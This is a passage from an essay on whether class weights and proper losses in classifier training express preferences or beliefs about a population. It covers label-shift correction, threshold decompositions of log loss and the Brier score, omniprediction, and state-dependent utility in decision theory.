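The population reading describes a Bayesian classifier almost literally. The classifier learns separately what the inputs of each class look like, then combines this with an estimate of how common each class is. Elkan points out that changing the class frequencies in the training set changes only that estimate. Someone inspecting the program could find the number that the weight changed, and it would be a base rate. A neural network has no such separate number, and whether weighting also changes what it learns about the inputs has to be tested by experiment.

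Another reason not to treat every class weight as a considered preference is that many engineers weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. Caplin and colleagues studied a pneumonia detector weighted this way. Fewer than 2 percent of its chest X-rays were positive, and the weight ratio was about 99 to 1. With that ratio, the ideal output for an X-ray with a 1 percent chance of showing pneumonia is 50 percent. Read as a preference, the ratio means that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But the same rule would give a rarer disease a larger weight even if it were milder, so the ratio measures how rare the disease is rather than how bad it would be to miss it. It is more natural to describe the engineer as training the network for an imaginary clinic where about half the patients have pneumonia.

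Some ways of putting costs into a loss can't be read as beliefs about another population. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) treats class weights as a special case of "utility-weighted" losses. Caplin and colleagues analyse a loss that scores the probability of each class separately, with weights that may depend on both the true class and the class being scored. Suppose the beliefs are 0.2 for a tumour, 0.3 for a cyst and 0.5 for nothing, and the engineer doubles only the penalty on the tumour probability when there is a tumour. By their formula, the best outputs are 0.33, 0.30 and 0.50, which add up to 1.13 and so can't be the class frequencies of any population. If she had doubled every term for patients with tumours, the outputs would have summed to one and described the second hospital.

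### When leaving out the weights misstates the belief

Medical researchers often recruit by diagnosis. In a *case-control study* they might enrol 500 people who have a disease and 500 who do not, because a random sample would contain too few sick people to learn from. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker use this design in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* to show how a classifier can learn its training data correctly and still give the wrong probabilities in practice.

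Suppose 10 percent of the population has a disease, but half the participants in a study do. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 in the population and 1 to 1 in the study, so a classifier trained on the study with plain log loss outputs odds that are nine times too high for the population. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.10, and an output of 0.9 to a true probability of 0.5. To recover the population's probabilities during training, the researchers must give each healthy participant nine times the weight of each sick one. The reweighted loss then encodes the correct belief about the population.

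This is a serious problem for any attempt to read a preference off the loss formula. The weight w and the frequency of the class in the training data affect the ideal output only through their product, so we can't tell whether a ratio of 9 to 1 introduces a tilt or removes one unless we know how the data were collected. LawZero's researchers could answer that they objected only to weights placed "artificially", and that here the artificial step was the recruitment. That seems right, but it changes the criterion to whether the weighted training data match the population that the forecasts are meant to describe. The same loss can then pass in one study and fail in another. The issue comes up often in medicine. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers deliberately train many risk scores on more balanced classes than doctors will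 meet in the clinic.

### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

An engineer doesn't have to retrain the classifier to change the population it describes. If the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class do not, she can multiply each output by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one and rescale:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_train(y|x) · π_new(y) / π_train(y)

where π(y) is the frequency of class y. This is the weighting formula again, with the frequency ratio as the class weight, applied after training. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of an outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient who has them is now more likely to have the disease, and a classifier trained before the outbreak will understate the risk. Almost nobody would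 say that correcting it gives the classifier a liking for disease.

The difficulty is to find the new frequencies when nobody has yet diagnosed the new patients. Label shift makes this possible, because it keeps the classifier's error rates within each class fixed. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of tumour scans and 10 percent of healthy ones, and at a new hospital it flags 18 percent of all scans. If π is the share of patients with tumours there, then

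0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18

so π is 0.10. With more classes the error rates form a table, the *confusion matrix*, and the engineer solves one equation for each class. The calculation was already standard when Saerens and colleagues wrote. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that its estimates converge on the true frequencies and bounded their error. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated, provided that the matrix is invertible. It would not be if the classifier flagged tumours and healthy scans at the same rate, since the number of flags would then reveal nothing about the number of tumours.

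Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the training frequencies, corrects every output with the formula above, averages the corrected outputs to get a new estimate of the frequencies, and repeats until the estimate settles. Suppose the classifier was trained on equal classes and gives only two outputs, 0.9 and 0.1, both calibrated for that mix. At the new hospital, 18 percent of scans get 0.9 and the rest get 0.1. The average output is 24 percent, below the starting estimate of 50 percent. Correcting the outputs for a base rate of 24 percent lowers the average to 16 percent, the next round gives 13 percent, and the estimate approaches 10 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.5, as in the case-control study.

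They tested the method on artificial data with 20 features. They trained small neural networks on 500 examples of each class and applied them to test sets with different class frequencies. When 10 percent of the test cases were positive, the method estimated 14.7 percent and the confusion matrix 18.1 percent. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, close to the 94.0 percent achievable with the true frequencies. When the test classes were equally common, as in training, the correction made almost no difference. A statistical test detected a change in class frequencies in all ten runs at every shifted frequency and in none of the ten runs without a shift.

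The repeated-averaging method requires the classifier's probabilities to be right for the training population, and those of modern networks often aren't. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) give an example where the method's error is proportional both to the size of the shift and to the classifier's miscalibration. They prove that the estimate converges on the true frequencies if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. Alexandari and colleagues calibrate the network before averaging, using a version of temperature scaling with an extra adjustable term for each class. This beat the confusion-matrix methods on images of digits, everyday objects and diabetic eye disease. Garg and colleagues attribute the advantage to information lost when the confusion-matrix methods reduce the classifier's outputs to a coarse table.

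A newer method, from Zhang, Batista and Kanhere's *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), relies less on calibration. It first counts the classes among the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects the prediction for each one using the count so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. Each step adds only the top class, so the exact probabilities matter less. The method gave better estimates than repeated averaging on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it assumes a fairly accurate classifier that is confident about most cases.

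### When the correction is wrong

All of these methods assume that inputs within each class look the same in both populations. This is reasonable when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Flores and colleagues contrast such cases with ones where the input causes the label, which is often the time until some later event. Suppose a program predicts heart attacks from age, and 10 percent of 70-year-olds have one within ten years wherever they live. A town with more old people will have more heart attacks, but 10 percent is still the right forecast for a 70-year-old there. A label-shift correction would raise that forecast and make the program's belief about 70-year-olds false.

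The assumption can also fail when the class does cause the input. A class such as "tumour" includes early and advanced tumours, which look different on a scan. If a screening programme starts to find more early ones, the typical tumour scan will change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* handles such changes by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and making the weaker assumption that only the subclass frequencies change.

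Unlabelled data may not show which assumption holds. Suppose a classifier that used to flag 18 percent of scans starts to flag 26 percent. The share of patients with tumours may have doubled from 10 to 20 percent, or the hospital may have bought a scanner that makes healthy tissue look suspicious, raising the false-alarm rate from 10 to 19 percent. Both explanations fit the count, but the first calls for higher tumour probabilities and the second for lower ones, at least on flagged scans. Garg and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the shift, different explanations of the same observations can call for different actions. Anyone who reads a class weight as a belief about another population, and uses that reading to justify applying the classifier to patients elsewhere, is therefore making a substantial claim about the world.

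### Choosing and mixing text

The same result covers the choice of text for training a language model. The input x is the text so far and the label y is the next word. Developers combine sources such as books, code and web pages, and they decide how often each one appears. If source s has weight λ_s, the ideal model's prediction is

p(y|x) = Σ_s P(s|x) · q_s(y|x), with P(s|x) ∝ λ_s · q_s(x)

Here q_s(x) is how common the text so far, x, is in source s, and q_s(y|x) is how often y follows x in that source. The prediction is the average of q_s(y|x) over the sources, weighted by how likely each source is to have produced x.

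Suppose half the corpus comes from British newspapers and half from American ones, and the text so far is a sentence about going up to the tenth floor, equally common in both. The next word is "lift" 80 percent of the time in the British papers and 10 percent in the American ones, so the model gives it a probability of 0.45. Doubling the weight on the British papers raises this to 0.57. But if the article has already mentioned a London address and is 99 percent likely to be British, the same doubling only moves the probability from 0.793 to 0.796. When the text so far identifies the source, a weight on the source is nearly a weight on the input alone, so it nearly cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Mixing proportions therefore mostly affect predictions when the source is unclear from the text so far.

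Filtering is different, because whether the filter keeps a document may depend on the words the model has to predict. The ideal model multiplies the probability of each next word by the share of documents with that continuation that the filter keeps, then rescales. Suppose an insult follows some opening 2 percent of the time, and a filter keeps 10 percent of the documents with the insult and 90 percent of those without it. The probability of the insult falls to about 0.2 percent. If developers instead weighted documents by how highly people rated them, the formula would be the same, but the weights would begin to look like rewards. A filter that removes every document of some kind gives those documents a weight of zero, and no later correction can recover how common they were.

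LawZero describes a text predictor as free of goals "relative to its training corpus". But a developer who includes every news article twice gets the same total training loss, for any model, as one who includes each article once and doubles its loss. Saying that the first has only changed the data while the second has introduced a preference would distinguish them only by how they implemented the same weighting. LawZero could call the duplicates artificial too, but it would then have to say which mixture of text is natural. A tumour classifier can be checked against the actual rate of tumours at a hospital, but there is no similar fact about how much of a corpus ought to be news.

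### The objection that some population always fits

The population reading may seem too easy to satisfy, because for any positive class weights, simple arithmetic gives an imaginary population in which the weighted output is exactly right. By the same reasoning, a politician who gives himself a 2/3 chance of winning an evenly balanced election has an accurate belief about a country where his odds are twice as good. Nobody would accept this as a defence of his forecast. If every skewed forecast counts as a belief about some population, calling an output a belief doesn't distinguish honest forecasts from wishful ones.

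The best reply is to name the population in advance and check the classifier's outputs against it. The population that matters to a patient is the one in which the doctor uses the classifier. An engineer could collect 100 scans from that hospital to which the weighted classifier gave an output of 1/3, and count how many of the patients had tumours. The expected number is 20 at the first hospital and 33 at the second. These differ by about three standard errors, so a sample of this size will usually tell them apart. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, show that under label shift a small labelled sample is also enough to correct the outputs, if the classifier has already been calibrated on plentiful data from its original population. By their bounds, cutting the error to a hundredth then takes about 100 times as many new labelled cases, compared with 1,000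 times as many when starting from scratch.

Unlabelled cases can help too, if label shift holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, studied sets of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. In wine-quality data, they changed the shares of three quality classes from 10, 40 and 50 percent to 40, 50 and 10. The sets then contained the correct class much less often than intended. Reweighting with class frequencies estimated from unlabelled data brought the rate nearly back to its target.

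So the population reading can be wrong about a particular hospital, which means it isn't empty. But finding that it is wrong doesn't show that the weights express a preference. Suppose one engineer doubled the tumour weight because she mistakenly expected tumours to become more common, and another doubled it because she was especially worried about missing one. Their classifiers would be identical and overstate the risk by the same amount. You would have to ask the engineers or read their notes to learn which of them had made a bad forecast and which a deliberate trade-off.

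Recording the two motives separately is also useful in practice. Suppose the second engineer's classifier moves to the hospital where 18.2 percent of patients have tumours. Its outputs are now calibrated, so a doctor who keeps the cut-off at 1/2 is treating a missed tumour and a needless biopsy as equally bad. To keep treating the missed tumour as twice as bad, she must lower the cut-off to 1/3. Flores and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping two numbers. They correct the probability using how common the disease is where the doctor works, and set the threshold using how much worse one error is than the other. A single class weight holds only the product of the two adjustments, so when one of them changes, nobody can update the weight without knowing what the other was.

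## The view that every loss favours some decisions, log loss included

When a hospital trains its classifier on plain log loss and leaves its doctors to weigh the harms of different errors, the training still favours some decisions over others. A theorem about proper losses shows that log loss is a sum of many small decision problems, one for each probability at which somebody might decide to act. Some of these problems carry far more weight in the sum than others.

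### Proper losses as sums of decisions

Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the stated probability p of a tumour is at least c. If a false alarm costs her c and a missed tumour costs 1 − c, then c is exactly the right threshold. Her *threshold loss*, ℓ_c(p, y), is 1 − c if there is a tumour and p is below c, c if there is no tumour and p is at least c, and zero otherwise. Under mild conditions, every proper loss for two outcomes is a weighted sum of threshold losses, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome:

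L(p, y) = ∫₀¹ w(c) · ℓ_c(p, y) dc, with w(c) = −H″(c)

Here H″ is the second derivative of the Bayes risk H and measures how sharply H bends. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and credits the more general result to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Savage showed in 1971 that the Bayes risk of a proper loss is always concave, so the weights are never negative. He also showed that any concave curve is the Bayes risk of some proper loss, so an engineer can choose almost any non-negative weights.

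A single threshold loss shows why the bend gives the weight. At belief q, the doctor's lowest expected loss is (1 − c)q if q is below c, and c(1 − q) if it is above. Plotted against q, these lines form a tent that peaks at c, where the slope drops by 1. In a weighted sum of such tents, the slope drops fastest where the weights are largest.

For the Brier score, H(q) = q(1 − q), so H″ = −2 and every threshold has weight 2. For log loss, H″(q) = −1/(q(1 − q)), so the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). Adding up the errors confirms this. When there is a tumour, a report of p is on the wrong side of every threshold c above p, and each error adds a loss of 1 − c. Weighted and summed, these losses come to ∫ dc/c from p to 1, which is −ln p, the log loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirmed the identity on simulated bets. In one simulated world, bettors who averaged several forecasts fell 0.0891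 bits per round short of an ideal bettor, and summing their extra losses over all thresholds gave the same figure.

Log loss gives a threshold of 50 percent a weight of 4 and a threshold of 1 percent a weight of about 101. It gives roughly as much total weight to thresholds between 0.1 and 1 percent as to those between 10 and 50 percent, while the Brier score gives the higher range about 44 times as much. Either loss can be described as treating decisions equally, because the Brier score spreads its weight evenly over probabilities and log loss spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the odds. The theory of proper losses does not establish either scale as the neutral one.

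Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the weights a practical meaning. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face can weight each threshold by how likely she is to meet it and how much would then be at stake. The Brier score suits a person who will be offered a bet that pays $2, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. Log loss suits someone whose important decisions concern very unlikely or very likely events, such as whether to insure a house against fire, where a 1 percent chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance call for different policies. The fit is imperfect, because log loss also gives weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which a homeowner would ignore.

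The weights also explain why the lopsided loss penalises a fully confident false alarm twice as much as a fully confident miss, even though it elicits honest reports. Its weight at threshold c is 6c, so it mostly reflects decisions with high thresholds, where false alarms are the worse error.

### A model that can learn only one distinction

Suppose a hospital has four equally large groups of patients, in which 1, 10, 40 and 60 percent have a disease. A small model can separate the 1 percent group from the 10 percent group, or the 40 percent group from the 60 percent group, but not both. It gives everyone in the pair it doesn't separate that pair's average rate.

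The gain from separating a pair is the Bayes risk at the pair's average rate minus the average of the two groups' own Bayes risks. For the low-risk pair under the Brier score, this is 0.0520 − 0.0500, or 0.0020. The table gives the gains under four losses, in nats for the versions of log loss. The weights in its last two rows follow from Gans's formula for the Bayes risk under class weights. They apply to thresholds on the belief, which the user recovers by undoing the distortion in the output.

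| Loss | Weight on threshold c | Gain from separating 1% and 10% | Gain from separating 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.0224 | 0.0201 |
| Log loss, double weight on the sick | 2/(c(1 − c)(1 + c)) | 0.0428 | 0.0269 |
| Log loss, double weight on the healthy | 2/(c(1 − c)(2 − c)) | 0.0230 | 0.0269 |

A model trained on the Brier score separates the high-risk pair because this improves its score five times as much as separating the low-risk pair would. With log loss, the model separates the low-risk pair instead, which reduces its loss slightly more. Both losses are strictly proper and both models are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor comparing their forecasts with observed frequencies would find nothing wrong with either.

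Yet the models help different doctors. Separating two groups is useful only to a doctor whose threshold for acting lies between their rates. A doctor who offers a cheap follow-up test at 5 percent risk needs to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from 10 percent, and a surgeon who operates at 50 percent needs to distinguish 40 percent from 60 percent. The doctor who considers a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm acts at 1/3, so neither distinction affects that doctor's decisions.

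In this example, the choice between two honest losses matters more than the class weight that LawZero objects to. Moving from the Brier score to log loss raises the ratio of the low-risk gain to the high-risk gain from 0.2 to 1.1. Doubling log loss's weight on sick patients raises the ratio only to 1.6, and the model still separates the low-risk pair. Doubling the weight on healthy patients instead lowers it to 0.86, so the model separates the high-risk pair. LawZero could reply that log loss at least treats the two classes alike, because it gives thresholds c and 1 − c the same weight. Doubling the weight on sick patients gives low thresholds, where a missed case is the worse error, up to twice the weight of the matching high ones. Log loss does avoid that asymmetry, but it still favours some decisions over others.

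A model with enough capacity and data would separate all four groups and output 1, 10, 40 and 60 percent under any strictly proper loss. For the small model, the choice of loss affects only which patients it groups together. Once the groups are fixed, the best single forecast for each is its average rate, whichever strictly proper loss is used.

A model restricted to a particular formula may also be unable to give every group its true rate. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) notes that different losses can then have different best linear predictors. Gans proves that log loss leads to beliefs at least as useful as the Brier score's for every decision, but assumes that one model's beliefs are a blurred version of the other's, which isn't true here.

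### Putting the decision into the loss

If every loss favours some decisions, an engineer who knows which decision her model will serve might as well choose a loss that favours it. The economists Clive Granger and Mark Machina made a similar argument in 2006. According to Gans, they showed that a decision problem determines its own loss, which is the utility someone gives up by acting on a forecast instead of on perfect information. For the doctor who acts at 1/3, this is a constant multiple of the threshold loss at 1/3. Gans accepts the argument for judging a forecasting method that is already fixed, but resists it for training, where changing the loss also changes what the model learns.

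*Loss-calibrated inference* applies a similar idea to Bayesian statistics, where exact beliefs are often too hard to compute and statisticians use a simpler distribution instead. Suppose an engineer's exact belief about next year's highest flood has two humps, with 90 percent of the probability near 2 metres and 10 percent near 6. A standard approximation with only one hump may cover the hump near 2 metres and leave out the flood that would overtop her 5-metre dam. A loss-calibrated method chooses the approximation partly by the losses that would result from decisions based on it. It may keep some probability above 5 metres even if it then describes ordinary floods less well.

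*Decision-focused learning* trains a predictor on the results of the decisions made from its predictions. For example, a delivery firm might predict the travel times on two routes and send its van along the one with the shorter prediction. Suppose the true times are 30 and 32 minutes. Predicting 32 and 31 has a lower squared error than predicting 50 and 52, but it sends the van along the slower route. A loss based only on when the van arrives is therefore lower for 50 and 52. With those predictions the firm delivers its parcels sooner, but a customer who asks how long the van will take is told a time that is 20 minutes too long.

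A threshold loss used alone has the same drawback. Levinstein's example is Alice, who takes an umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5. Any two forecasts on the same side of 2/5 lead her to the same act, so they have the same expected loss. The threshold loss is proper, because no report does better than her belief, but it isn't strictly proper, because many other reports do equally well. Levinstein shows that a loss is strictly proper, and so elicits exact beliefs, if its weight is positive at almost every threshold. Such a loss gives some weight to almost every possible decision, so it is far from indifferent to decisions.

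Flores and colleagues propose a compromise for judging finished medical models. They think log loss covers far too wide a range of conditions to be clinically useful, so they ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible frequency of the disease and average performance only between those bounds. This range of frequencies amounts to a range of thresholds, because when the odds of disease double, a correctly adjusted classifier halves the odds its original output must reach before it acts. Within the range, they spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, as log loss does, because a disease can be a hundred times as common in one population as in another.

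Clipping also sacrifices some precision about beliefs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that clipping a strictly proper loss leaves it proper but not strictly proper. If forecasts are clipped to between 5 and 50 percent, forecasts of 1 and 4 percent receive the same loss. A doctor who never acts below 5 percent doesn't need to distinguish them, but an insurer might.

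Flores and colleagues tested their approach on scores that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The scores worked noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients when judged by the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure that depends only on how well a model ranks patients. Their analysis separated the sharpness of the predictions from their calibration. The predictions for African American patients were indeed sharper, but they were badly miscalibrated, while those for white patients had almost no calibration error. The public data set was too small to support general conclusions about the two groups, but it illustrates how a measure that seems to involve no weighing of different errors can miss one that would affect treatment.

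### One predictor for many decisions

A loss built around one decision works well only when the forecasts are used for that decision. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show in *U-Calibration* that a good score on one proper loss isn't enough when a forecaster doesn't know her users' utilities.

Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster announces either 0 or 100 percent each morning and is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not it rains. Her average Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 of someone who always says 50 percent. A gambler who bets on rain wins 0.9 when it rains and loses 0.1 when it doesn't. If he bets against rain, he wins 0.1 when it stays dry and loses 0.9 when it rains. He should therefore bet on rain whenever its probability is above 10 percent. If he follows the constant forecast, he always bets on rain and makes 0.4 a day on average, compared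 with 0.3 if he follows the forecaster with the better Brier score.

Log loss doesn't protect him either. If the forecaster says 5 and 95 percent instead of 0 and 100, her average log loss is 0.640, lower than the constant forecast's 0.693, and the gambler places the same bets.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure a forecaster by her *U-calibration error*, the largest amount by which her forecasts do worse than a constant base-rate forecast under any bounded proper loss. If it is small, no user with bounded stakes would have done much better by using the base rate instead. The threshold decomposition makes the error practical to check, because the worst single threshold accounts for at least half of it. Ordinary calibration would also protect every user, but it is harder to achieve. Over T days, their algorithm keeps the expected U-calibration error to the order of √T, while no method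 can guarantee a total calibration error below the order of T^0.528.

But a constant forecast is a weak benchmark. *Omniprediction* uses a stronger one, a class of predictors that can use information about each case. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) describes a procedure in which the engineer trains one predictor without choosing a loss. Each user then treats its probabilities as correct and picks the action that minimises her expected loss. The predictor is an omnipredictor if every user whose loss is in a given family does nearly as well as she would have done with the best predictor in the class for her loss. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) describes one training method, which works like a game between two players. One builds a mixture of losses to represent the worst case, and the other finds the predictor that does best against it.

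*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that a forecaster who predicts cases one at a time, without knowing what will come next, can't serve every user, even when she has only two simple rivals. For any forecasting method, there is a sequence of cases and a proper loss, with values between 0 and 1, on which she falls behind by at least T/12 after T cases. This is because a proper loss can jump at any threshold, and an adversary can pick the threshold after seeing the outcomes.

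The result changes if no threshold can have too much weight. Liu and colleagues show that a single forecaster can serve all *mixable* proper losses at once, with a shortfall that grows only as about T^(1/3). Mixability is the condition in Vovk's theorem about log loss. In terms of threshold weights, a loss is mixable if its weight at every threshold is at most some fixed multiple of log loss's weight there. The Brier score is mixable, but a single threshold loss isn't, because all its weight is at one threshold. The same forecaster can also serve any finite list of bounded losses, including threshold losses, if she knows the list in advance.

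This is a good reply to the claim that the decision *must* go into the loss, but it doesn't make a limited model neutral. In the hospital with four groups, the Brier score favours the model that separates the high-risk pair, while log loss favours the one that separates the low-risk pair. Only a model that separates both pairs can serve both kinds of user, and the engineer couldn't use one. An omnipredictor avoids the choice by being more complex than the predictors it is compared with. According to *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, an efficient earlier construction combines a number of simple models that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the shortfall that users will tolerate, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many models.

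The theory is also much less tidy with more than two outcomes. Threshold losses generate all the proper losses for two classes, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more classes, no family of simple losses with a fixed number of parameters does the same. A forecaster can even be well calibrated for each class separately and still serve some users badly. So for a language model that predicts the next word, nobody can use a curve of weights to tell which decisions the loss favours, although a model of limited size still has to leave some distinctions out.

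### Caring about errors and caring about outcomes

A proper loss does contain a preference of a kind, since its weights determine how much each sort of error matters. This is different from preferring that one outcome should happen. Liu and colleagues write the decomposition in a form that keeps the two apart:

L(p, y) = C(y) + ∫₀¹ w(c) · ℓ_c(p, y) dc

The term C(y) is the loss the forecaster incurs when y happens, whatever she forecast, like the fine for every tumour. The weights w(c) apply only to the extra loss from a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold.

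Alice's losses in the umbrella example split the same way. If it rains, she loses 1 with an umbrella and 4 without. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with an umbrella and 0 without. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so Levinstein subtracts 1 from both rain losses. This leaves a loss of 3 for getting caught without an umbrella and 2 for carrying one needlessly, which gives her threshold of 2/5.

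For log loss, C(y) is zero with or without a class weight, so neither version contains the preference between outcomes that LawZero's own definition of a goal requires. Both contain only preferences about errors. Fornasiere and colleagues could keep the definition and drop the doubled weight as their example of a preference. They would then have to accept that unweighted log loss also favours some errors over others, and explain why this is harmless when a preference between outcomes is not.

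One explanation is that a preference about errors gives a forecaster no reason to want rain or sunshine. Levinstein's argument supports this only under his stated assumption that neither Alice's beliefs nor her actions affect the weather.

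## The view that probability and utility cannot be separated from the outside

A proper loss elicits honest reports from a forecaster who minds a given loss equally whatever happens. Suppose instead that she forecasts whether the local river will flood, and that a flood would leave her short of money. A strictly proper loss L sets what she pays after each forecast, and she minds paying a dollar k times as much if the river floods. If her belief in a flood is q, she chooses her report p to minimise

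k·q·L(p, 1) + (1 − q)·L(p, 0)

This is the expected loss under a class weight of k, so her best report is tilted in the same way:

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

If k is 2 and she believes the chance of a flood is 0.20, she reports 0.33. A neighbour who has no stake in the river and believes the chance is 0.33 makes the same report.

Neither another strictly proper loss nor a set of bets will tell the two women apart. The formula holds for every such loss. Each woman accepts a small bet that wins a dollars in a flood and loses b dollars otherwise when kqa is greater than (1 − q)b, so her choices depend on k and q only through kq/(1 − q). Sceptics conclude that choices and reports reveal only a combination of probability and utility. If they are right, nobody who sees only a classifier's outputs can apply LawZero's distinction to it.

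### Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

The factor k can come from ordinary finances. Suppose the forecaster's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and she has $100,000 normally but $50,000 after a flood. The slope of the logarithm is one divided by her wealth, so an extra dollar adds twice as much utility after a flood, and k is 2.

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, hoped to avoid such effects by keeping payments small, since any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a small range. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, find that this "hypothesis of rigidity" is not enough. Cutting the flood forecaster's payments from $100 to one cent leaves k at 2, because the curve's slope at $50,000 still differs from its slope at $100,000, even though the curve is nearly straight around each level of wealth. Kadane and Winkler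 therefore add the condition that the expert's fortune apart from the payments must be independent of the event, as it would be if the forecaster had full flood insurance.

Other ways of asking lead to the same formula. In a lottery procedure, the questioner offers the forecaster a choice between a prize if the river floods and the same prize with a known chance p, and adjusts p until she doesn't care which she gets. If the prize is worth k times as much to her in a flood, the bet on the flood is worth kq and the known chance is worth p(kq + 1 − q). Setting them equal gives p = kq/(kq + 1 − q) again. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999; first published in 1988 as an article by Kadane and Winkler) compares this procedure with scoring rules and with promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event occurs. When utility is linear in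 money, all three recover the forecaster's true belief, however much she stands to lose. Like the fine for every tumour, a flood that destroys her house then gives her reason to dread the event but doesn't change how much a dollar is worth to her.

If the expert's utility is curved but she has no stake in the event, the lottery still recovers her belief, because the prize adds the same amount to her utility whether or not the event happens. A scoring rule distorts her report. Suppose a forecaster has logarithmic utility and her entire wealth will be a payment of 1 minus her squared error. With a belief of 0.20 she reports 0.305, and with a belief of 0.80 she reports 0.695, hedging to avoid ending up with very little. If she also has savings of 100 on the same scale, a belief of 0.20 becomes a report of 0.201, which fits the result of Kadane and colleagues that this distortion vanishes as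 the payments shrink. The distortion treats both outcomes alike, as focal loss does, and only a stake in the event would tilt her reports towards one of them.

Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results for a market in equilibrium, and an example suggests why. Suppose a trader with $100 and logarithmic utility believes that an event has a probability of 0.80, and contracts that pay $1 if it happens cost 50 cents each. She does best to buy 120 contracts, leaving her with $160 if the event happens and $40 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is then worth a quarter as much to her if the event happens as it is if it doesn't, so k is 1/4. If she is asked for a forecast under any strictly proper loss with small payments, she reports 0.50, the market price. Traders with other beliefs would also buy or sell until their reports matched the price, so the questioner would learn nothing about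 any trader's beliefs.

### Savage's convention

Economists usually avoid the problem by making an assumption about utility. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an *act* assigns a consequence to every possible *state* of the world, and an agent ranks all the acts. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, if the ranking obeys Savage's axioms, exactly one probability distribution over the states represents it, together with a bounded utility for the consequences. But *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that the probability is unique only because Savage implicitly assumes that a given consequence has the same utility in every state.

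Without that assumption, the value of an act f is

Σ_s P(s) · u(s, f(s))

where the utility u can depend on the state s. Now multiply each P(s) by any positive number w(s), divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. Every product in the sum changes by the same constant, so the ranking of acts stays the same. An observer can make the probabilities almost anything, provided that no possible state gets a probability of zero. The flood forecaster is the case with two states and weights of k and 1.

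Savage's convention is to choose the version in which utility doesn't depend on the state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane objected that an agent's choices can satisfy this convention in two ways that imply different probabilities. Their argument uses currencies. Suppose the pound will end the year either strong, buying $2, or weak, buying $1, and a trader is indifferent between receiving £1 if it is strong and £1 if it is weak. An economist who assumes that a pound has constant value to her infers that she gives each state a probability of 1/2. But £1 in the strong state is $2, so she is also indifferent between $2 if the pound is strong and $1 if it is weak. An economist who assumes that a dollar has constant value to her infers that she gives the strong state a probability of 1/3. Both economists follow Savage's convention, and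 no bet in either currency can show which of them is right.

The trader may still have a definite belief about how likely a strong pound is, even though her trades don't reveal it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that different representations, including ones with state-dependent utilities, may determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On this view, the inability to read her belief from her trades would frustrate an auditor, but it wouldn't make the distinction between belief and preference meaningless.

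### Probabilities that move with desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without Savage's division between states and consequences, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Preferences, probabilities and utilities all apply to propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent only has to rank things that could happen given how she thinks the world works. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that Savage's theory also requires her to rank causally impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss determines the weather.

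With fewer preferences to go on, the probabilities are less certain. Set the scale so that the utility of a proposition that is bound to be true is zero. Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restates and Broome presents in this form, allows the changes

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c·U(A)) and U′(A) = a·U(A) / (1 + c·U(A))

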